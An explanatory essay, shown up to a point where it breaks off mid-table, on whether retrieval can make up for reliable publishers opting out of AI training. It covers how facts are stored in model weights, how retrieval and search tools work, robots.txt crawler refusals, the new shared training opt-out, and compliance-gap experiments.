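# Can retrieval replace training when reliable sources opt out of AI training?

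## How a model stores facts and how it looks them up

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes its answers by predicting one piece of text after another. It can take facts from its weights, the numbers that training sets and that hold what it has learned, or from its input, the text it reads while answering. Parametric knowledge is the facts a model can state from its weights alone. Retrieval means fetching text from outside the model while it answers, for example with a search tool, and adding that text to its input. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020) combined the two in one system, with the weights as one memory and a searchable copy of Wikipedia as the other.

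Many reliable publishers now refuse to let AI companies train on their text, but few unreliable sites do. Sites usually state this opt-out in robots.txt, a file of instructions that automated crawlers can ignore. As a result of these opt-outs, a model's weights store less information from reliable sources. One proposed remedy is to let the model look up those sources when it needs them to answer a question.

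In a hypothetical case, a medical journal reports, based on patient records, that a common heart drug can damage the liver when people take it with a common antifungal. No other outlet has reported the finding, and the journal's publisher does not allow AI training on its articles. Health forums and supplement shops, which do allow it, have called the combination harmless for years. A patient asks an AI model whether she can take the two drugs together.

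### Facts in the weights

Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, the first stage, in which it predicts the next word across an enormous body of text. After each batch, the training program adjusts the model's weights to make the correct next words slightly more probable. The model stores a fact as a shift in these probabilities rather than as a record. For example, "Florence" becomes a likely continuation of "Dante was born in".

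Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, watched single facts go in. They took half-trained versions of OLMo, an open model, and resumed the training with made-up passages mixed into the normal text, one of them about a fictional government of Mars. Each time the model met a passage, the probability it gave to the right answer jumped, then sank again as training moved on to other things. Their measure of what remains after t further training steps is a ratio:

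R(t) = [ℓ(peak + t) − ℓ(before)] / [ℓ(peak) − ℓ(before)]

Here ℓ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. R is 1 when the gain is at its peak and 0 when the gain is entirely lost. If a fact reappears in training before R reaches zero, the new gain adds to what remains of the earlier one. After that, the model has to learn the fact from scratch, which is how Chang and colleagues explain models' poor grasp of rare facts. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same effect in terms of the training signal, with common facts pushing the weights steadily in one direction and rare facts pushing them infrequently and erratically.

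Researchers can also measure how much room a fact takes in a model, at least in an artificial setting. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) treated a fact as a triple of name, attribute and value, such as (Anya Forger, birthday, 10/2/1996). They trained models on biographies of invented people, so they could count exactly how many bits of information there were to learn. Models stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, storage of useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. A single journal article might appear only once or twice in a web-sized corpus, far less often than the facts in these experiments.

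Better reasoning does not fill such gaps, because many facts cannot be deduced from others. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a founding year. General knowledge may narrow it to some 500 plausible years, but the model must still store about 9 bits to identify the right one. Across 100 open models with known release dates, Li found no sign that newer models hold more of these facts than older ones of the same size. The liver finding is also this kind of fact. A pharmacologist might guess some drug interactions from chemistry, but would need patient records to learn of one that showed up only there.

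Older evidence from real models fits this picture. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. The 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM correctly answered 25% of trivia questions with about 10 such documents and more than 55% of those with 10,000. They then retrained a smaller model with the relevant documents removed. Accuracy dropped sharply on facts that had been common in the text but hardly changed on rare facts, because the original model had barely learned them.

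Later research on stronger models suggests that they often store rare facts but have trouble recalling them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately. They tested storage by having a model continue a Wikipedia passage cut off just before the answer, and recall by asking ordinary questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, both among the strongest of the 13 models tested, had stored 95–98% of 2,150 facts. Gemini-3-Pro could directly recall 63% of the facts it had stored from the least-visited fifth of pages, compared with 85% from the most-visited fifth. When models could reason before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

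So "held weakly" can mean either that a rare fact left no usable trace in the weights or that it left one that an ordinary question fails to reach. Extra reasoning helps mainly in the second case. Wikipedia is also an easy source to test on, because developers are likely to favour it in training. The liver finding was never in the training data, so the model has nothing to recall. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes other gaps in medical knowledge, called "ontology deserts", which are groups of terms that formal medical vocabularies define but that rarely appear in running text. The weights encode little or nothing about these terms.

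A blank in the weights does not reliably produce a blank answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why with a link between writing and judging. A model that produces only true statements could also be used as a judge of which statements are true, so difficulty in judging sets a floor under errors in writing:

error rate in writing ≳ 2 × error rate in telling valid statements from invalid ones

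A model can't reliably judge whether a birthday, or any other fact with no pattern behind it, is correct unless it has learned that particular fact. The result from Kalai and colleagues implies that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so models score better by guessing. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. *PhantomBench* (2026) identifies healthcare and law as fields where such invention is especially worrying, because rare terms are common there and users often lack the expertise to notice.

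The patient who asks a model without search is worse off than this, because the model's weights store information from years of forum posts on her question. Some would probably reply that the combination is fine.

### Looking the fact up

Retrieval starts with a collection of documents to search, called the datastore. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages of the usual design. A program first cuts the documents into short passages. A separate, smaller model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages on similar topics have vectors that are close together. These vectors form the index.

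When the patient asks her question, the system turns it into a vector too. The retriever, the component that picks passages, selects those whose vectors are nearest to it. The system gives the model these passages along with the question, and the model uses both to write its answer, ideally with a citation for each claim. Ni and colleagues stress that every stage can add errors, since the retriever may bring back the wrong passages and the model may misuse the right ones. Nearness in the index reflects how similar the subjects are. A forum post headed with the names of both drugs may therefore be as close to the patient's question as the journal article is, even if the post is false.

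Some systems search a fixed datastore, which is a collection that someone assembles once. Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, built one of 1.4 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) from web pages, books, code and scientific papers, including 6.5 billion tokens of biomedical articles. They cut it into passages of 256 words and gave the model the three best passages for each question, placing the best one closest to the question. Researchers like fixed datastores because they can change one part of a system while holding everything else constant. But a fixed datastore contains nothing published after it was assembled, and it includes the journal's finding only if the builder could copy it.

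In live web search, the model makes more of the decisions. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, its documentation for search in Claude, the model first decides whether to search. If it does, it writes a query, the service returns the results, and the model can repeat this several times before it answers with citations. A single fact usually takes one to three searches, and a comparison takes ten or more. Newer versions of the tool also let the model write a small program that removes irrelevant results before the model reads them. OpenAI's tool works similarly. Its reasoning models can open a page and search within it, and OpenAI's *Web search* distinguishes the few sources an answer cites from the longer list of pages the model consulted.

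Whether the model decides to search matters a great deal here. Anthropic says that Claude searches for news, prices and facts that may have changed, and answers directly from "stable knowledge", such as established facts and the fundamentals of science. The patient's question about whether two old drugs mix well could fit either category. It sounds like something settled long ago, and the model has learned an answer to it. Developers can force a search, but in OpenAI's automatic setting it is optional.

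"Live" search tools also vary in how much they rely on saved pages. OpenAI lets developers switch its tool to saved pages only. According to AWS's *Web search*, Amazon's version by default both finds and reads pages in a snapshot of the web that Amazon hosts. If the snapshot lacks a page, the model may tell the user or answer from whatever else it has.

When everything works, the patient gets a very different reply. The model searches for the two drug names and finds the journal article, which was not in its training data, along with a couple of forum threads. It then passes the article's warning on to the patient, with a link.

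### The replacement argument

Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, suggest that designers divide their text on purpose, some of it to train on and some to keep outside and consult. They point out that people do something similar when they keep reasoning skills in their heads and leave facts to books and notes. With opt-outs, publishers make the division, and they make it for reasons that have little to do with what a model would best learn by heart. The replacement argument holds that the result can still be satisfactory, because retrieval can make up for the absence of reliable sources from the weights. It needs five premises:

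1. Access: a system can still read sources that refuse training when it answers a question.
2. Loss: what the weights lose is mostly facts that a passage can state.
3. Recovery: the model searches when it should, finds the passage, and answers as well as if it had trained on it.
4. Deference: when the passage and the model's learned belief disagree, the model follows the passage if the passage is right, and not otherwise.
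5. Ranking: when passages disagree with each other, the system can tell which source to trust.

In the patient's case, Access means that the publisher lets the search tool open the article. Loss means that the article's value lies in its warning, which fits in a sentence. Recovery means that the model gets from her question to that sentence. Deference means that the model gives the sentence more weight than the forum posts it learned from in training, and Ranking means that it gives the sentence more weight than the forum threads in the search results.

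Recovery is judged against a model that did train on the journal. For rare facts, that standard is lower than it sounds, because such a model would have seen the liver article only once or twice and might have retained nothing from it. A model learns facts better when many publications repeat them, so retrieval has more to match for those facts.

The argument fails if Access, Recovery or Deference fails outright. If publishers that refuse training also block search tools, their articles can't be retrieved. If models seldom search for information they lack, having the article available makes little difference. The worse failure of Deference is when a model reads the warning but still repeats what the forums say. The argument then fails in the case that prompted it, where training included the bad sources but not the good one. The other failure is when a model believes whatever it retrieves.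 Such a model can still be useful, but its reliability depends entirely on Ranking.

Partial failures only limit the argument, but they compound. The warning gets through if the article is open to the search tool and the model searches, finds the article, prefers it to the forum threads and follows it. If each of these five steps had a 90% chance of success, a number made up for illustration, and the chances were independent, the warning would get through about 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power).

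If Loss were false, the argument would have a narrower scope. A model that never trained on medical journals might also be worse at weighing a clinical trial against an anecdote, and retrieving a passage would not give it that skill. Retrieval would then work for looking things up but not for judgement. If the model also needed the missing skill to understand the retrieved article, that would weaken Recovery too.

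If systems cannot rank sources on the open web, developers can choose the sources instead, a fallback that the argument's other premises lack. Anthropic and OpenAI both let developers restrict search to named sites, so a hospital could limit a model to journals and drug regulators and never need it to judge a forum. But someone has to write the list, and it will leave out good sources that nobody thought of. Without ranking, the argument holds only where people can agree on such a list, which is probably easier for drug safety than for politics.

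## Refusing training is not the same as refusing retrieval

A hospital can restrict its model to a list of trusted journals, but the list helps only if those journals allow the model to read them. The Access premise is that a system answering a question can still read sources that refuse training. This can hold in principle, because a site can refuse training and still allow other uses of its text. In practice, many publishers refuse several uses together, some on purpose and some because their controls don't separate those uses.

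### Four uses of a web page

*Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers* (Fox, 2026) lists four uses of pages that a publisher can allow or refuse. The first is training, in which a company's crawler copies pages into the text that future models will learn from. The second is search indexing, in which a crawler copies pages so that a search engine can find them later. The third is an AI answer that a search engine writes from pages already in its index, such as the AI Overviews in Google's search results. The fourth is a user-triggered fetch, in which a chatbot opens a page to answer someone's question. A chatbot that looks something up depends on the last three. It usually finds a page through a search index, then either works from the stored copy or opens the page itself.

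A site's robots.txt file can set different rules for different crawlers, listing which parts of the site each may fetch. A site can therefore refuse one use and allow another if the AI company runs a separate crawler for each. At OpenAI, GPTBot collects text for training, OAI-SearchBot serves ChatGPT's search, and ChatGPT-User opens pages during a conversation. A journal that refuses only GPTBot stays out of OpenAI's future models but can still appear in ChatGPT's answers.

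| Use | Names a site can refuse | How a refusal takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training | GPTBot, ClaudeBot, CCBot, Google-Extended | robots.txt, if the company honours it |
| Search indexing | Googlebot, Bingbot, OAI-SearchBot | robots.txt, if the company honours it |
| AI answers from a search index | Mostly none, because no crawler visits at that moment | Settings in the search engine's tools for site owners, or tags in the page |
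| Fetches triggered by a user | ChatGPT-User | The site's server turns the request away |

CCBot gathers a public archive of the web that AI companies often train on, though none of them runs it. Google-Extended has no crawler of its own. *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a switch for pages that Google's ordinary crawlers collect, which controls both the training of Google's Gemini models and "grounding" in the Gemini app, meaning basing an answer on retrieved pages.

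Robots.txt does little to limit the fourth use because, as Fox reports, most user-triggered fetchers ignore it. The usual defence is that such a fetch resembles a person opening the page in a browser. To keep these fetchers out, a site has to recognise them by the name they send and return an error instead of the page, which works only if they send their real name.

A chatbot may be able to open an article even though the publisher has told it not to, which helps the case that retrieval can replace training. But a system that depends on ignoring refusals is unreliable, since any publisher that notices can block the chatbot instead of just asking it to stay away.

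Sites also block AI search by accident. Claude's web search uses the search engine Brave, and Fox warns that a site that blocks Googlebot also blocks Brave. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web pages for many sites, offers one setting that blocks AI training and another that disallows it. The blocking setting also stops Google, Bing and Apple from crawling the site for search. A web host or a company's legal department may have set up such a block without telling the people who run the site. If somebody at the medical journal picked the wrong setting, the liver article would disappear from search even though the publisher objected only to training.

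### What news publishers refuse

In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) measured how often sites refuse AI crawlers. They used 4,079 sites already classed by Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates news outlets by hand. The 3,369 reputable sites all had high or very high ratings for factual reporting and a high rating for credibility. The 710 misinformation sites had low ratings on both and carried the label "questionable source" or "conspiracy-pseudoscience". The researchers fetched each site's robots.txt from seven places, in case sites treat regions differently, and searched the files for 63 names of AI crawlers and fetchers.

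Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable sites blocked at least one AI agent from the entire site, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Only about three-quarters of working misinformation sites had the file, compared with 96% of reputable ones. Among all working sites, then, about 58% of reputable sites and 7% of misinformation sites blocked at least one agent this way. Reputable sites named 15.5 AI agents on average, compared with 0.77 for misinformation sites.

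Archived copies of the files show that 23% of reputable sites refused at least one AI agent in September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot. That share rose to 50% by January 2024 and nearly 60% by May 2025. Among misinformation sites, the share rose from 4.6% to 9.2% over the same period.

Reputable news sites are more popular on average, and popular sites may have more staff to maintain such files. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues checked for this and concluded that popularity alone does not explain the difference. Of the 14 misinformation sites they could examine among the world's 10,000 most visited sites, ten blocked no AI crawlers.

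These headline figures count a refusal of any AI agent, so they do not separate training from retrieval. The counts for single agents do. GPTBot stands for training and ChatGPT-User for reading at answer time, and the same archived files give the share of reputable sites that refused each:

| Date | Refused GPTBot | Refused ChatGPT-User | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 45.1% | 25.2% | 56% |
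| May 2024 | 52.7% | 34.9% | 66% |
| September 2024 | 52.4% | 36.9% | 70% |
| January 2025 | 52.0% | 41.3% | 79% |
| May 2025 | 52.5% | 45.1% | 86% |

Refusals of GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, levelled off in the spring of 2024, but refusals of ChatGPT-User, which reads pages when ChatGPT answers a question, kept rising. The published counts do not show how many sites refuse both. If nearly every site that refuses ChatGPT-User also refuses GPTBot, which seems likely, then by May 2025 about 86% of the reputable news sites that refused GPTBot also refused ChatGPT-User.

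This weakens Access's case for retrieval, which starts from an imbalance in training text, where reliable sites are missing and unreliable ones are present. A chatbot that obeyed robots.txt when it opened pages would face much the same imbalance, because fewer than 5% of misinformation sites refused ChatGPT-User or any other single agent.

Some publishers may not have meant to refuse retrieval. About a quarter of reputable sites block more than ten agents, and three regional American newspaper sites block 54 each. Volunteers maintain lists of AI crawlers for site owners to copy, and a site that copies one refuses training, search and user fetches at once. That would explain why the two columns converge, although nobody has asked the publishers whether this is what happened.

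Other refusals were clearly deliberate. In June 2024, news outlets reported that PerplexityBot, the crawler of the AI search company Perplexity, had disobeyed robots.txt. The following month, 26 reputable sites that had partly allowed it changed their files to refuse it entirely. An AI company that takes pages against a site's wishes may later lose the site's cooperation.

A stated refusal is also different from a working block. To test for blocks, Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each site's homepage under an ordinary name and then under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. About 25% of reputable sites and 26% of misinformation sites blocked ClaudeBot. For the other name, Anthropic-AI, the figures were 18% and 10%. The large gap between reputable and misinformation sites is therefore in their stated refusals, and it is much smaller or absent in their actual blocks. Of the 56 misinformation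 sites that blocked both names, only one also refused both in its robots.txt. Perhaps hosting companies set many of these blocks and the site owners never considered the matter.

The figures date from May 2025 and cover news sites, mostly in English. They include few if any medical journals, whose publishers may have different reasons to refuse. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not check whether crawlers obeyed the files, though earlier research they cite found that major crawlers generally do.

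### A shared signal for training

Refusing crawlers by name means that a site has to keep up with an ever longer list of names. On 30 October 2026 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI backed a way to refuse training at all of them at once. An Anthropic engineer, Kevin Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, proposed that sites write an ordinary robots.txt group but put the name of a purpose where the name of a crawler would go. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces the draft's example:

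```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The first line covers training by every participating company. The second refuses training for the whole site, since every path begins with a slash. The third allows it for the press kit and overrides the second there because the longer matching path takes precedence, as in any robots.txt file. Kelley reused the existing format because Google's software, for one, ignores lines in robots.txt that it does not recognise, so a new kind of instruction would have had no effect on it (Sasson, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*).

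A publisher that wants to use the new shared signal has to add it to its robots.txt file. Many sites already have a group headed with an asterisk, which applies to any crawler the file does not name. Sasson notes that such a group never counts as the new signal, even if it blocks every crawler.

None of the four companies honoured the token on the day they announced it. Microsoft will begin on 1 February 2027, and Google plans to begin early in 2027. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI promises support "in the coming months" and keeps the existing controls for each of its crawlers. Kelley wrote that Anthropic had begun building support but gave no date. Google already uses the token as a publisher. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google blocks 41 AI crawlers from Maps in its own robots.txt* that in November Google set the training opt-out for Maps and listed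 41 AI crawlers by name alongside it, but not its own Google-Extended.

The draft has no official status. Anyone may submit one to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards and receives more than a thousand drafts a year. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, expects that the lack of official status may hardly matter, because a signal that the four largest search and AI providers all read could become the standard in practice. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, points out that publishers still depend on each company to honour the signal voluntarily.

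In principle, the token helps the argument that retrieval can replace training, because it gives publishers an easy way to refuse training alone. Some might use it instead of long block lists that also shut out ChatGPT-User. Cooper, however, criticises it for having no counterpart for search or for use at answer time. A site therefore cannot write "search yes, training no" in the same simple form, even though Google and Microsoft together run almost the entire web search market. An IETF working group has spent nearly two years defining such preferences. It has largely settled what "AI training" means and has provisionally agreed on "search", but it is still arguing about grounding and other uses of text by a finished model, so the use that retrieval depends on has no agreed name.

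Google will treat the token as more than a refusal of training. According to the company's announcement, quoted in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026), if a site sets the token and does not mention Google-Extended, Google will act as if the site had refused Google-Extended. Google-Extended also controls grounding in the Gemini app, so the site will also drop out of the answers Gemini bases on web pages. A publisher can get back in by explicitly allowing Google-Extended, but this also gives Google permission to train, so a publisher cannot refuse training for Gemini and still allow retrieval.

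Microsoft, by contrast, lets sites control training and retrieval separately. *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) lists one setting for training, another for grounding, and a third that allows grounding in Microsoft's own products but not in the service it sells to other companies. A newspaper could keep its articles out of Microsoft's training and still let Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, cite them. None of these choices affects a site's ordinary ranking in Bing.

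The third setting could affect smaller AI companies that buy search results from Microsoft instead of crawling the web. If a site chose this setting, it would disappear from their results but remain available to Copilot.

The change also carries a risk for publishers that opted out earlier. Microsoft used to treat two older page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as a refusal of AI use. Publishers that rely on them have until 1 March 2027 to choose new settings, and their restrictions lapse if they do nothing. Publishers that have forgotten the old tags could therefore open their sites to both training and retrieval without deciding to.

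### AI answers inside search engines

Google-Extended does not cover AI Overviews or AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search. Both draw on the ordinary search index. For a long time, a site that wanted to stay in Google's results could opt out of these features only indirectly. Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* describes controls over snippets and image previews, which also apply to AI Overviews. Using these controls would also have changed how a publisher's pages looked in ordinary results.

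The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British competition regulator, pressed for a better option. In June 2026 Google added a switch to Search Console, its dashboard for site owners, that removes a site from AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* presents the switch as a response to publishers and to regulators such as the CMA. The switch first applied to whole domains, and the CMA's timetable requires Google to add control over single pages by 3 March 2027, according to PPC Land, a trade publication on online marketing. Using the switch does not by itself lower a site's ranking in ordinary results. It also does not affect training, for which Google still directs site owners to Google-Extended, PPC Land reports.

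So a publisher now has three controls at Google. Googlebot governs ordinary search, the new switch governs AI answers within search, and Google-Extended governs both training and grounding for Gemini. Suppose the medical journal sets the shared token once Google supports it and changes nothing else. A patient who types her question into Google Search could still see the liver warning in an AI Overview. If she asks the Gemini app the same question, the app won't be able to draw on the journal's pages.

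Copyright law may come to separate training from retrieval too. In a pre-publication report in May 2025, the US Copyright Office considered whether AI is covered by fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission. It thought retrieval was less likely to be transformative, one of the main considerations in fair use, when the system produces summaries or shortened versions of articles instead of links to them. Dow Jones, which publishes the *Wall Street Journal*, had already sued Perplexity in October 2024 over answers that draw on its articles. Courts do not have to follow the Office, but if they do, retrieval could need permission in cases where training does not, which is the reverse of what the replacement argument assumes.

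European rules so far cover training more than retrieval. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to following the preferences that sites express in machine-readable form, and Cooper traces the IETF's work partly to that code. In December 2025, the European Commission opened a competition investigation into how Google uses publishers' content for AI answers in search. The British and European cases both rest on Google's power in search. A publisher that fears losing search traffic if it refuses AI answers has little bargaining power. Rules that protect its ranking reduce that fear, so they may lead more publishers to refuse retrieval.

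### Why publishers refuse both, and what could change that

A news publisher has good reason to dislike retrieval more than training. Little of an article may remain in a model's weights after training, as earlier experiments on rare facts showed. Retrieval gives the content of a fresh article to a reader who might otherwise have visited the site, seen its advertisements and perhaps subscribed. *The Keyword*, a marketing publication, reports that desktop users clicked through 47.5% less often on results with an AI Overview, and that Google's traffic to publishers worldwide fell by about a third in the year to November 2025. Both figures are second-hand, and the second includes every cause of the fall, so they are better evidence of how much publishers worry about retrieval than of how much traffic it takes from them.

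AI companies can offer citations in return. A citation brings a newspaper money only when somebody clicks on it, and many readers will stop at the answer. A medical journal, however, typically earns its income from libraries and authors, and it doesn't lose that income when a chatbot warns a patient. Its authors want doctors to know about the liver finding, so a citation helps them even if few people follow the link. Fox advises most sites not to block search crawlers. Earlier disputes over Google's use of web pages support this advice, since some publishers that opted out decided they had lost too much of their audience.

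Payment addresses the newspaper's complaint more directly. The Keyword reports that Microsoft has launched a programme that pays publishers for contributing to Copilot's answers, and that OpenAI has made agreements directly with publishers. A company with a licence can read a site that refuses everyone else through robots.txt or a server block. This is probably the most reliable form of Access, because both sides have a reason to keep it working.

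But under licensing, Access depends on the product. One chatbot may be able to read a newspaper that another cannot, and users can't easily tell which sources their chatbot couldn't read. Deals also favour large publishers with widely read archives. A small journal with one important finding has less to sell, and an AI company may not know it needs that finding until a patient asks about it.

Many facts appear on more than one page, so a single refusal does little harm. If a newspaper refuses every AI agent, its scoop will still reach a chatbot through the outlets that report it the next day, though perhaps without the original's details and qualifications. The liver finding, however, has appeared in only one journal. Until a drug regulator or another outlet reports it, the answer a patient gets depends on which AI agents that journal allows.

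## What a model loses when good sources are left out of training

If the medical journal opts out of training and AI companies respect that, models won't be trained on its liver article. The Loss premise is that a model loses mostly facts when sources opt out, and that a retrieved passage could supply those facts later. Researchers can test this by training one model on text that includes the sites that opted out and another on the same text without them.

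### The compliance gap

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, ran this comparison and named the difference in performance the compliance gap. For any given test:

compliance gap = score with all text − score without opted-out text

A positive gap means that the model does worse when trained without the sites that opted out. The gap depends on the test, the size of the model and the length of training, so the effect of opt-outs can't be reduced to a single number.

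Fan and colleagues started from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages selected from Common Crawl, the public archive that CCBot gathers. Common Crawl follows a site's robots.txt on the day it visits, so the archive still holds old pages from sites that refused later. The researchers therefore applied the refusals in place in January 2025 to the whole collection, removing any document whose site disallowed all crawlers or at least one of 11 named AI crawlers. This cut the tokens by 8%. News, science and health sites lost the most documents, but the overall mix of topics and formats barely changed. News articles became slightly rarer and personal blogs slightly more common.

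They then measured the gap in two ways. To measure it directly, they trained models with 1.5 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, with or without the refusing sites. To use less compute, they also took a model trained without those sites and restored some of their text in the last stretch of training. They did this once with a total of 100 billion tokens and once with 1.7 trillion.

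| Test | How the models were trained | Without refusing sites | With them | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten general tests | From scratch, 100 billion tokens | 42.8 | 42.5 | −0.3 |
| *New York Times* questions | From scratch, 100 billion | 27.5 | 28.9 | +1.4 |
| *New York Times* questions | News restored late, 1.7 trillion | 30.2 | 30.1 | −0.1 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | Medical text restored late, 100 billion | 57.4 | 57.0 | −0.4 |
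| PubMedQA (medical research) | Medical text restored late, 1.7 trillion | 61.4 | 63.0 | +1.6 |
| Health and science claims | Medical text restored late, 100 billion | 41.5 | 42.1 | +0.6 |
| Health and science claims | Medical text restored late, 1.7 trillion | 44.5 | 46.9 | +2.4 |

On general knowledge, the model trained without the refusing sites came out slightly ahead. Its lead comes entirely from Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, where it scored 57.5 against 52.2. Without Winogrande, it falls slightly behind, averaging 41.1 against 41.4. Neither difference in the averages means much. Both models are also weak. On CommonsenseQA, which offers five answers to each question, both scored about 20%, the score for guessing, so that test can't show whether leaving out the sites made a model worse.

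Fan and colleagues also tested a more extreme case, in which every news publisher opts out. They removed 1,158 news sites from the remaining text, about another 4% of the tokens, and trained a third model. Its general average was 42.6. It did no worse on questions about political claims or facts that change over time, where news should help most.

Losses did appear on two parts of Pinocchio, a benchmark of factual questions. One part covers facts from tables, lists and databases, and the other contains false claims that people wrote to mislead a model. Fan and colleagues suggest that science and medical sites supply much of the structured text, and that newspapers help a model resist false claims. They did not test either explanation separately.

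Medicine showed the clearest gap. After the longer training, restoring text from nine medical sites, including WebMD, BioMed Central and the *JAMA* journals' site, improved both medical scores. Restoring news or science text changed PubMedQA by no more than 0.2 points. Fan and colleagues treat the medical result as a real effect and most other differences in that comparison as noise.

Even the medical result is uncertain. PubMedQA's standard test set has 500 questions, so if the 1.6-point difference was measured on that set, it amounts to eight questions. After the shorter training, restoring medical text lowered the PubMedQA score slightly. Medicine may have stood out because there was more text to restore. The nine medical sites supplied about 10 billion tokens, compared with about 1 billion from the ten news sites.

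The *New York Times* result is weaker still. The test has 1,000 questions with four options each, so guessing scores about 25%, and chance can easily move a score by 1.4 points. A model trained on all the opted-out text only late in training scored 26.9%, lower than the 27.5% scored by the model never trained on it.

### Why so little is missing

A site's opt-out covers its own pages, but its text often appears elsewhere. Fan and colleagues searched for documents that shared a run of 50 tokens with pages from the *New York Times*. These documents made up 0.354% of the full collection and 0.267% of the filtered one, so about three-quarters of the matches remained after filtering. For Medical Xpress, a health news site, about nine-tenths remained.

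Some of the surviving text consisted of *Times* articles that bloggers had copied. Medical Xpress, however, had often republished reports from other organizations. One match was a report from Stanford's medical school on a blood test for chronic fatigue syndrome, which an Australian site for doctors had also republished. Another was an Associated Press report on the first coronavirus cases in Wuhan. Filtering out Medical Xpress removes its copy of such a report but leaves the others.

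A search for identical wording also misses articles that report the same fact in different words. These figures therefore probably underestimate how many facts survive, at least among facts that interest more than one publisher.

Much larger models did well on the *Times* questions without being given the articles. DeepSeek-R1 answered 99.0% correctly with the relevant article and 91.7% without it, and GPT-4o answered 89.8% correctly without it. These models may have learned the facts from other sites, ruled out the wrong options by reasoning, or trained on the *Times* itself.

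A model may have been trained on a source even if that source refuses training or charges for access. Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, tested OpenAI's models on 34 technical books from O'Reilly Media, which had no licensing agreement with OpenAI. They showed each model a real paragraph next to three paraphrases and asked it to pick the original. If a model picks correctly more often for books published before its training ended than for later ones, it was probably trained on the earlier books.

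The researchers summarised the results with a score that is 0.5 when a model's success does not separate earlier books from later ones, and 1 when it separates them perfectly. On text behind the paywall, GPT-4o scored 0.82, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 0.96. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.54 and the smaller GPT-4o Mini 0.56. All the books were in LibGen, a pirate library, which is one way they could have reached the training data. The sample is small, two of the supposedly unseen books were contaminated, and one of the three researchers, Tim O'Reilly, founded the publisher.

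A later paper, *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026), gives more reason for caution about such tests. It examined nine other methods for detecting whether a model trained on a text. All rely heavily on exact wording, and they became much less reliable when the researchers trained models on paraphrases that kept the meaning. A model can therefore learn what a book says without recognising its sentences. If a model recognises a paywalled book, that is some evidence that it trained on the book, but a failure to recognise the book is poor evidence that the model lacks its facts.

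### Larger models that honour opt-outs

The gap is near zero at 1.5 billion weights, but it might be wider in larger models, which memorise more of their training data and so could lose more when a source is missing. Fan and colleagues leave this question open. Answering it directly would mean training a large model twice, once with the source and once without, and no one seems to have published such an experiment.

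The closest example is Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss universities and the country's supercomputing centre. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. In January 2025, the developers collected robots.txt files for the largest domains in their web data, up to a million English and a million non-English ones, and applied the rules in them to pages crawled since 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens.

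On MMLU, a widely used exam covering 57 subjects, the smaller Apertus model scored 61.6%. OLMo 2, which is also fully open and slightly smaller, scored 60.5%, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights scored 63.4%. The larger Apertus model scored 65.2%, well behind Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, at 75.9%.

The pattern was similar a year later. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, trained both models further and kept the opt-outs. They used a version of MMLU in which models reason before answering:

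| Size | Apertus 1.5 | Other fully open models | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (7–9 billion weights) | 62.9 | 59.4 (OLMo 3), 62.6 (Marin) | 76.7 |
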